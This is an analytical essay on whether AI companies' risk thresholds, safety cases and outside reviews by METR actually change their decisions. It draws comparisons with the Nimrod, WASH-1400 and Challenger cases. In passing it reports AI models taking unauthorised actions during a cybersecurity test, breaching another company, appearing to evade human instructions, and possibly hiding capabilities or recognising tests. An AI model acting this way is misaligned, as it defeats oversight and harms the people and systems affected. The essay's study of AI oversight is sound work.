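Some critics think the companies want regulation because it would protect them from smaller competitors. Trump instead asked why chief executives would seek rules that could cripple their own businesses. The details of the proposed rules are better evidence of the companies' motives than either suspicion. Ronacher notes, for example, that Amodei suggested METR as an outside evaluator, and that METR has strong ties to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Those ties would make METR a less independent check, but they do not show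 that Amodei made up the danger.

Lennard argues that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction lets them avoid discussing the harm that AI already does, and that it came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi had tested a version of this idea in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Reading about existential risks made people more worried about those risks, but no less worried about present harms. The experiments could not show how such warnings affect what legislators spend their time on. Sanders, at least, has campaigned on both existential risks and present harms, and has proposed halting data centre construction until Congress passes an AI safety law.

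### Low estimates and investment

People who dismiss the danger face a similar accusation, that they are protecting their investments. Basu lists a booming stock market and data-centre construction among the reasons AI appeals to Trump. On the day of his "hoax" posts, Trump phoned a conference in Los Angeles during an interview with Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia. He assured thousands of technology executives, investors and founders that "the robots will not be taking over". Many of them stood to lose money if governments slowed AI development.

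But many people with low estimates have no such investment. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who gave low estimates, had a financial incentive to be accurate. Newport and Marx doubt the predictions of extinction and are severe critics of the industry. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, considers AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust and was already calling such fears exaggerated about a decade ago. He worked for Facebook then and now runs an AI company, AMI Labs. He has therefore had a financial interest throughout, but his view cannot be a response to the current boom.

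Financial interest is too flexible an explanation to be much use by itself. Critics say it leads Amodei to exaggerate the danger and others in the industry to deny it, although they all make money when investors believe in AI. It also doesn't explain why Trump became more willing to admit that AI was risky, since he had as much reason to want a rising stock market in November as in September.

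## Do AI developers' thresholds and risk reports change what they do?

People who quote a p(doom) rarely say what they would do differently if the number changed. AI developers claim to have decided this in advance for their own models. Each leading company publishes a safety framework listing the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. If the frameworks work, a worse assessment should change what the company does.

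### From a test to a precaution

Under a typical framework, the developer tests a model for a particular ability, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon. It compares the result with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its policy calls for precautions. If the model has reached that level, the developer must apply precautions such as better protection against theft of the model, filters that block dangerous requests, or a delay.

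Developers use a model's abilities as a stand-in for its risk because abilities are easier to measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares thresholds based on ability with thresholds based on training compute and on risk. The computing power used to train a model is even easier to measure, but it is a weaker indicator of danger. The European Union's AI Act uses a level of 10²⁵ operations only to pick out models that need closer scrutiny. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

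Koessler and colleagues think the best use of a risk threshold is to help set capability thresholds. Suppose a government decides that no AI model may raise the yearly probability of a successful biological attack by more than 0.1 percentage points. Experts believe that 50 groups try each year and that each has a 0.001% chance of success, so the probability without AI is about 0.05%. A model with moderate biological skill would double each group's chance, adding 0.05 points, which is within the limit. A model with advanced skill would multiply each group's chance by five, adding 0.2 points. Advanced skill therefore becomes the capability threshold, and the safeguards for models that reach it must remove at least half of the added risk. After that, the company can test models for skill without recalculating the risk each time.

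### Why the estimate should not decide alone

Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions, not determine them, because the estimates are so unreliable. There have been few accidents to learn from, and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them. A company that crosses a risk threshold could therefore have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, without automatically having to cancel a launch.

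Setting a limit in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to prefer a low estimate. In the example, the estimated added risk falls to 0.1 points if an expert thinks advanced skill would triple each group's chance rather than multiply it by five. The company could then release the model without safeguards, and nobody could prove the expert wrong. Banks faced a similar temptation when lower default estimates reduced the capital they needed.

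Regulators could check the estimates, or require companies to use outside assessors. Koessler and colleagues also suggest asking different people about each step of an attack, so that no assessor judges the overall risk. These measures would help, but a company has a strong reason to distort the estimate if a limit determines its decision. Making the limit only one input to the decision would weaken that incentive, but would also make the limit easier to ignore.

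Competition creates another problem. Regulators may want to count only the risk that a model adds to what already exists. If a company also includes the models it expects rivals to release in that baseline, its own model will seem to add very little risk. Every company could reason this way, and each would then act recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

### Who should set the limit?

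In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object that developers are setting limits that the public should set. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the AI industry, and their main concern is military AI. They rely on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technologists should only measure the risk, and elected representatives and regulators should decide how much to accept, because that is a question about values.

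Some critics argue that AI companies set their own limits on risk because no government has said how much risk from AI is acceptable. In their view, the companies justify these limits by citing an arms race with China and speculative existential risks. The companies also use terms from safety engineering, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", for weaker procedures. People may then believe that an AI system has met a standard like the one for nuclear reactors, although nobody has set such a standard for AI.

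This history makes the older industries look somewhat better than they were. The US Atomic Energy Commission's staff adopted their one-in-a-million goal informally, without a public debate, although the commission's successor consulted the public on safety goals in the 1980s. Regulators also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the highest annual probability they accept for an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

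The argument about legitimacy doesn't depend on that history, and Koessler and colleagues largely share it. They call regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds but want companies to start experimenting with them in the meantime. Khlaaf and Myers West fear that the companies' provisional limits will become the accepted ones. This is most likely to happen where a regulator lacks the expertise to propose alternatives.

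The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to define measurable risk tiers for each of several large-scale risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control. They must base the tiers on capabilities, may add risk estimates, and must include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They must also explain how they judge whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. A company may develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must reduce them, or restrict or withdraw the model, and then assess it again.

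The code doesn't set a figure for acceptable risk, so developers still choose their own limits. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed while Meta refused. But following the code is a way to comply with the AI Act, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules for these models. A company that ignored its own limit would therefore risk a fine.

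### The Nimrod safety case

Developers increasingly defend their decisions with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British industry and armed forces have used safety cases for decades. The worst failure of these safety cases involved an RAF Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely leaked onto a very hot pipe, a danger that had been part of the design for decades.

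The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005 to find dangers like this one. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. BAE presented the task as complete although about 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% were unclassified. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, failed to object. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming such documents "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for danger.

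He found that BAE had misled its customer about the unfinished work. The ministry and the adviser had nothing to gain from a fire, but they also overlooked the danger because they were sincerely confident and didn't look closely.

AI developers could make the same mistake with a model that has been in use for months without a disaster. Safe use is evidence of safety, as it was for the Nimrod, but it is weakest for rare failures. It also becomes outdated much faster for AI, because a company may replace its best model several times a year.

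The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is built like a safety case and rests on eight claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic also listed ways the argument could fail. For example, the models might have more hidden ability, or recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod team did not question its own case in this way. Anthropic wrote the section itself, however, and it wants to go on using the models.

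### What developers did with their assessments

The main decisions since 2025 are easier to compare side by side.

| Date | Assessment | What the developer's rule required | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Google DeepMind: Gemini 2.5 Pro has reached a warning level for cyberattacks | Prepare for the threshold above it | Tested more often, hurried work on safeguards, kept the model available |
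| February 2026 | None | Anthropic: stop training at a threshold unless sure of safety | Removed the rule |
| August 2026 | Anthropic: AI has sped up its research, but not by a factor of two | Treat a doubling as crossing the threshold | Kept the risk rating at "low" |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic: it expects to reach the threshold with future models | A flexible response, with no automatic halt | Told investors |
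| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic: security and alignment fall short of what the next model needs | A new standard of its own | Delayed the next model's main training by at least six weeks |
| By December 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra is "Critical" for cyberattacks | 2025 framework: halt development until a standard for Critical safeguards exists | Made the model public and released a successor |

### Anthropic removes its pause rule

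Anthropic's original framework tied training decisions directly to assessments of its models. According to Semafor, Anthropic had promised to halt a model's training at a set threshold if it was not sure of the model's safety. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this rule with a more flexible system. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

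No test result prompted the change. The executive's reason was about other companies, so a different estimate of the danger from Anthropic's own models would probably have made no difference. The argument is reasonable if stopping would only let a less careful developer take the lead. But it is also the reasoning Koessler and colleagues warned about, and it supports Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint, because a company that sets its own limit can also remove it.

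OpenAI had made a similar exception in its April 2025 framework, which allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and say publicly that it is adjusting its requirements.

The new policy was more candid than keeping a promise that Anthropic no longer intended to honour. But within nine months, in November, Anthropic said it had met a threshold, and a rule of the old kind would have required it to stop unless it was certain of safety. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons between its first two risk reports. Such revisions can clarify a vague definition, but they make it harder to know whether the company would have crossed the old thresholds.

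### A conclusion ahead of its evidence

In its February risk report, Anthropic said there was a "very low" chance of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The evaluator METR (2026) reviewed this section in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence "inadequate to establish this".

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It also criticised the argument for considering only full automation, since AI could speed up research dangerously before it replaced the researchers. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating on the original evidence alone. It agreed because of its own later tests, and because nobody had reported that the model could automate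 any important field.

This order of events resembles that of the sabotage review described earlier, in which METR was also reassured by weeks of public use. The rating may well have been correct given the later evidence, but Anthropic could not have based the rating on that evidence. The conclusion was also already out of date. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that neither the report nor the review covered Claude Mythos Preview, the more capable model Anthropic had announced in April.

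The tests were also becoming too easy. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. It still thought the model probably couldn't reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted earlier trends and partly because of information from Anthropic. A test that is too easy for a model can't show that the model is below a threshold. The developer then has to rely on judgement, which gives its interests more influence.

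### Just under a factor of two

Anthropic's 186-page August report covered February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's reading of it, notes that none of the ratings rose above "low". Anthropic did raise two of them, however. It raised the rating for misalignment, as described earlier, and the rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons rose after Anthropic discovered that one of its filters had had a gap for eleven months.

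A company that only wanted to reassure people would have had little reason to publish the gap. Another commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, says its writer had been sceptical of such reports but changed his mind because Anthropic had revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

Anthropic's closest judgment was on automated research, where its threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress compared with the rate before AI helped. The public report said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from one of the company's indicators that progress had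 sped up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR later put the acceleration at about 2, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. If the August figure was equally uncertain, the range is a 90% interval, and an estimate is as likely to be too high by a given proportion as too low, then a central estimate of 1.97 leaves about a 48% chance that the true figure is above 2. Under the same assumptions, the company would have to act once its central estimate passed about 1.4 to be 90% sure of staying below 2. A safety margin of the kind the EU's code requires would work this way, and would have made the difference between 1.97 and 2 irrelevant.

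### METR's November assessment

On 5 November METR published two documents. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) didn't mention that the estimate covered only well-specified tasks, which matters because such tasks are the easiest to measure.

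METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. That is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one. Both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain how to interpret the evidence.

The terms of such reviews vary. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed the report's misalignment section in October, they saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the November assessment, METR had much more access and could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything important.

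Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that this kind of oversight is too weak. Amodei had compared METR's role to that of bank supervisors. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties, while METR can embarrass a company but not punish it.

Embarrassment may still have had some effect. On 10 November, five days after METR's findings, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this because the threshold applies whether the company observes the acceleration or expects it.

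METR's assessment may have changed Anthropic's judgement, or the company may have reached the same view independently. The filing suggests another motive, avoiding lawsuits. A company that sells shares can be sued for leaving out an important risk, so its lawyers have reason to disclose a threshold that it might soon cross. Disclosure would protect the company against what Power calls secondary risk. Anthropic could also accept that it had met the threshold without withdrawing its August statement about existing models, because it based the new statement on future ones.

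### Six weeks or three days?

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The delay did not affect models already on sale. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

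The delay looks much smaller when measured by its effect on AI progress. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, modelled this effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The model gave a median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though he thought this was slightly too low.

A six-week delay can have so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Suppose the next model would make research 6% faster than the current one does. Getting it 42 days late would then set research back by 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days.

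Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving future models. Amodei proposes that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Their results don't independently confirm Lifland's, since they used the AI Futures Project's own model.

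Häggström (2026) considers the promise hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. Investors seemed untroubled. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the news. The essay also contained other news, so the rise does not prove that investors thought the delay would cost Anthropic little.

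Amodei said the purpose of this delay was to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. A forecast of two to three days is a fair objection if the aim was the broader one of buying time for governments and researchers. But six weeks of work by many skilled people might achieve something useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. How much it reduces the risk depends on the quality of that work, which the AI Futures Project did not try to estimate.

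Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided it needed a higher standard of security than it had at the time. He did not publish a risk estimate for the next model or say what level of security would allow training to begin. The sequence of events is equally consistent with a decision informed by the assessment of accelerating research, a response to public criticism, or an ordinary judgement that the company's security was not ready. Amodei said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he gave no test for reaching that conclusion.

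### Pauses after incidents

Earlier in the year, incidents had led Anthropic and OpenAI to pause training. In late July, Anthropic disclosed two incidents involving its models. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic then paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after incidents with its own models.

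Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and gave its pretraining researchers similar tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team could return to its usual work only after meeting set security criteria, whereas Amodei announced the November delay with a date.

The summer pauses suggest that a company can respond faster to an incident than to a rating. This is partly sensible, since an incident is better evidence than a forecast and often reveals what needs fixing. It is also harder to reinterpret than an estimate of 1.97. But a company that waits for an incident would act too late to prevent a disaster that would happen only once, and thresholds were supposed to cover that case.

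### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyberattacks, the highest danger level in its framework. Under the April 2025 version, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

An outside test supports the rating. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never broken in. The conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

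OpenAI's original 2023 framework barred the company from developing a model further if the model was still rated Critical after accounting for its safeguards. The 2025 version instead required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified what safeguards a Critical model needs. OpenAI writes that specification itself, so it can end the halt without anyone else's approval.

Despite the rating, people outside the company were using GPT-6 Astra by October, and GPT-6.2 Astra was public by November. OpenAI may still have followed its framework, since a Critical model with strong enough safeguards might pass even the 2023 rule. The rating may have determined how strong the model's safeguards were. If so, it informed how OpenAI released the model, but perhaps not the decision to release it.

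The rating was probably not mere reassurance, because a company trying to look safe would avoid its own most alarming category. It could serve as advertising, as critics say of extinction warnings, because it also signals to customers that the model is exceptionally capable. But the British test showed that the model could do what the rating implied, so advertising is less needed to explain the rating.

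Google DeepMind's framework includes a warning level below each threshold to give the company time to prepare. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the warning level for cyberattacks in 2025. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards, and it kept the model on sale, as its rules allowed. The warning therefore seems to have changed the company's preparations at little commercial cost. Crossing the threshold itself would have been a harder test, because the safeguards would have had to be ready before release.

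## How can an outsider tell justification from decision input?

Outsiders cannot watch a company's managers weigh a risk estimate. Christina Boswell faced a similar problem when studying the European Commission's migration officials, who said they funded research to improve policy. So she chose three indicators that a researcher can observe: how closely the research fits the organisation's needs, how much decision-makers engage with its detail, and how keen they are to publicise it.

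| Indicator | Instrumental use | Legitimising use | Substantiating use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the organisation's needs | Close: topics follow performance targets | Loose: arrangements follow what others expect | Topics follow the lines of a dispute |
| Decision-makers' engagement | They read the research closely and use it | They leave it to the research unit | They pick topics and quote findings, but ignore the methods |
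| Publicity | No particular interest | Wide | Aimed at the people they need to persuade |

In the European Migration Network, engagement was the most informative of the three signs. One official had never discussed the network with colleagues and said "no-one's really mentioned it". Yet the Commission paid for shiny brochures and sent the first reports to members of the European Parliament, governments and campaign groups, with letters from its director general. People who promote research that their own policy staff barely know about are probably seeking legitimacy.

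Publicity is harder to interpret at an AI company. Amodei argues that sharing detailed risk analyses improves public oversight, and that companies copy each other's responsible practices to compete for staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Someone who thinks this way would publicise a risk report even if the report had informed the decision.

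Outsiders would learn more from seeing how decision-makers engage with an estimate, but they need access to see this. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. But they were studying how much AI was speeding up research, not how executives used the answer.

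Boswell's indicators describe how an organisation treats research in general. An outsider needs more specific tests to judge whether a single estimate informed a single decision or only justified it, and all of these tests can mislead.

### Dates and approvals

An estimate that arrives after an irreversible decision did not inform it. To check the order, an outsider needs the dates of both, but companies often publish only the date of the estimate. Officials may also have heard the findings months before publication, in a draft or a conversation, so a late publication date does not prove that they decided without them. An early publication date is even weaker evidence that the estimate informed the decision, because people can make up their minds, order a study and only then announce what they decided.

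Outsiders can also ask whether approval of the study depended on the expected answer. Someone who wants information has the most reason to pay for a study when its result could fall on either side of the cut-off. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did nearly the opposite when it approved its reactor study, WASH-1400, only after Rasmussen gave a reassuring rough estimate. Wellock recounts that nuclear companies had earlier asked why anyone should study the consequences of accidents if the probabilities were low. The commission at first agreed to restrict that part of the work.

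Asking for a rough answer first can be innocent. Nobody had done a study like this before, and a sponsor may want some sign that the method will work before spending millions of dollars on it. Minutes, letters and diaries can help to show why a sponsor asked, but outsiders rarely see them in time. Wellock relied on a staff member's notebook, and his account appeared 48 years after the decision. Such records are evidence of what a sponsor hoped for, which may differ from what the study finds, as it did in this case.

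### Limits that move

A decision-maker who intends to use an estimate can say beforehand what value would change the decision. The best evidence of that intention is a dated document that gives both the value and the action that would follow. After Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training in the summer of 2026, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" as well as ad hoc decisions to slow down.

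The lack of a stated threshold is only weak evidence that an estimate was used to justify a decision rather than inform it. Many decisions depend on several factors, and a fixed threshold gives people a reason to skew the estimate they compare with it. A published threshold can also mislead if it is so high that no plausible estimate could reach it, or if people move it when the results get close.

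The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger accident, describes how NASA set a time limit for the shuttle's engines. NASA originally required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice the time it wanted to certify. Inspectors then found cracks in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. Halving that time would have given a limit of less than 690 seconds, but NASA set the limit at 1,375. Officials argued that they had not abandoned the rule, because only a completely broken blade counted as a failure.

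They may have been right that cracks grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them. But somebody who saw only the final limit and test results would have concluded that the engine passed. Outsiders therefore need the whole history of a limit. That history is most informative when a company reaches a limit it announced earlier and then takes the costly action it promised.

### When the number changes

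If an estimate drives a decision, a large enough change in the estimate should change the decision. Researchers can check this if they have two estimates of the same quantity and little else has changed. They can also recalculate the decision without the estimate, as Hahn and Ritz did when they took the social cost of carbon out of 53 American policies. If the decision stays the same, the estimate may have served only as justification, or the decision may be right at every plausible value.

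When a decision changes along with an estimate, it can wrongly appear that the estimate informed the decision, because a new policy may have caused both changes. In 2017 the US Environmental Protection Agency cut its estimate of the cost of carbon emissions and proposed to repeal a climate rule, both as a result of the same presidential order. Researchers therefore have to check which changed first and whether anyone had a reason besides the policy to change the estimate.

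Decisions can also change without any new estimate. Sam Altman said OpenAI had to pause training because its models had breached another company, Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". OpenAI will evidently pause training for a reason its chief executive finds convincing, so outsiders can ask whether a risk rating has ever led it to do so.

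### What the summary leaves out

Anyone can compare a technical report with its summary to check whether the summary includes the report's uncertainty. In their review of WASH-1400, Lewis and colleagues criticised the study's summary as overconfident but called the study itself "a conscientious and honest effort". The people who do a calculation and the people who describe it to the public can have different aims. In *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, Chilk (1979) relayed an unusual remedy that allowed regulatory staff to send out the summary only with a copy of the critical review attached.

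Every summary leaves something out, but an outsider can check whether the omissions tend to favor one conclusion. A hurried writer should lose reassuring and alarming details about equally often. The WASH-1400 summary played down later cancers and the margins of error, and both choices made reactors look safer.

Who left out the caveats also matters. METR gave a wide range around its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny reports that, on one index of test scores, METR's result fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when other developers' models were included. If a journalist prints only "twice as fast", the omission tells readers nothing about METR's or Anthropic's motives. Even when an organisation writes the misleading summary itself, the people who made the decision may have read the full report.

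### Errors that lean one way

Where outcomes eventually become known, researchers can check whether errors across many estimates tend to favour the estimator. The German banks are the clearest example, since their default estimates were 22% to 29% lower when capital requirements depended on those estimates.

Errors can also lean one way when no one is skewing the estimates. Comparing estimates made with and without money at stake largely rules out a recession as the cause, but it doesn't rule out the winner's curse.

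Users can correct for a consistent bias in the estimates, whatever its cause. To undo a shortfall of 22% to 29%, they would multiply each estimate by about 1.3 to 1.4. They still could not tell which individual estimates someone had deliberately skewed.

### The space shuttle's two failure rates

The remaining test is whether insiders act on a different number from the one their organisation gives the public. NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight at 1 in 100, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman, who examined both estimates, pointed out that at the managers' rate NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

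| Who made the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre, who reported to the managers | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The engineers disagreed with each other as well as with managers. Rocketdyne's engineers, who worked for the company that sold the engines, were 33 times as optimistic as Marshall's.

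The shuttle's record was closer to the more pessimistic estimates. Challenger broke up on the programme's 25th flight. At the engineers' rate of 1 in 100, the chance of losing a shuttle by then was about 22%, but at the managers' rate it was only 0.025%. NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, by the time it retired the fleet in 2011.

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep NASA's funding, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. NASA's decision to put a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, on board Challenger is some evidence that they were sincere, since it would have been very reckless if they had privately accepted a risk of 1 in 100.

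The managers may also have been stating a goal. A safety officer had calculated that about 1 in 25 earlier rockets failed. NASA officials objected that those rockets were unmanned, and that the shuttle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it carried people. Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

Some of the engineers acted on their own view of the danger. The day before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals for the booster rockets, argued for hours that it would be too cold to fly. Their managers agreed at first but gave way after NASA officials objected. Price recounts that one official asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?"

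An organisation can have good reasons to use two numbers. Lewis and colleagues noted that WASH-1400 aimed for a realistic estimate, whereas regulators add a margin of caution when they license a reactor. An outsider must therefore establish that both numbers are answers to the same question. If they are, a large gap is good evidence that the organisation could have given the public a better estimate, even if nobody can tell why it didn't.

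### Two cases side by side

The same study can inform one decision and justify another, so an outsider has to choose a decision before applying the tests. For WASH-1400, the decision considered here is to continue licensing large reactors, which officials defended with the study. For Anthropic, it is the decision to delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and the estimate considered is that its progress had roughly doubled in speed.

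| Test | WASH-1400 and reactor licensing | Anthropic's delay in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the estimate come before the decision? | Points to justification: licensing was already well under way | Mixed: Anthropic had an estimate by August, but the date of its decision is private |
| Did approval of the study depend on the expected answer? | Points to justification: approval followed a reassuring guess | Points to informing: METR took no payment and reached an awkward conclusion |
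| Did anyone state beforehand what value would change the choice? | Points to justification: the goal of one in a million was informal | Points to justification: the policy's threshold required no delay |
| Did the decision move with the estimate? | Mixed: licensing went on, but expected early deaths stayed low | Mixed: the decision changed while the estimate stayed at about two |
| Did the uncertainty survive in the summary? | Points to justification: the summary played it down | Does not apply: Amodei gave no risk estimate for the next model |
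| Do errors lean towards the estimator's interest? | Unknown: one study, with errors in both directions | Unknown: too few assessments |
| Do insiders act on a different number? | No sign: the regulator's staff thought the core-melt figure too high | Private: Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

The evidence suggests fairly clearly that the study was used to justify reactor licensing decisions in the 1970s. It did influence decisions about which safety problems to work on, but this took time. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues complained that the regulator's priorities did not yet reflect the study's findings about small leaks and human error. Those priorities changed after Three Mile Island. Much of the best evidence about how the study was used came out late. In 1975 an outsider could compare the summary with the main report, but could not read the notebook that recorded what the commissioners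 wanted.

In Anthropic's case, the decision changed between August and November, although the estimated speed-up only went from just below two to about two. That difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so something else probably contributed.

Several things could explain Anthropic's decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes mounting criticism from AI safety researchers and campaigners whom the company had once counted as its closest allies. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that pressure for a slowdown had grown as AI models appeared to evade human instructions. In September, Amodei had called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), partly because AI had advanced so fast since the summer. METR's estimate cannot explain why he took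 that position, because METR did not publish it until November, though Anthropic's internal figures might.

The decision in January will provide more evidence. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. An extension would be costly, and would suggest that an unfavourable assessment can change the schedule. Outsiders would learn much less from a start in January, because Anthropic has not published the standard it has to meet.

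### Why one decision is rarely enough

Most of these signs are weak on their own. Suppose late estimates appear in 60% of decisions where the estimate serves only as justification, and in 40% of decisions that the estimate informs. For an outsider who starts undecided, seeing a late estimate raises the probability of justification from 50% to 60%. Three independent signs of the same strength would raise it to 77%. But signs from a single decision are seldom independent, since one tight deadline can produce a late estimate, an unstated cut-off and a careless summary.

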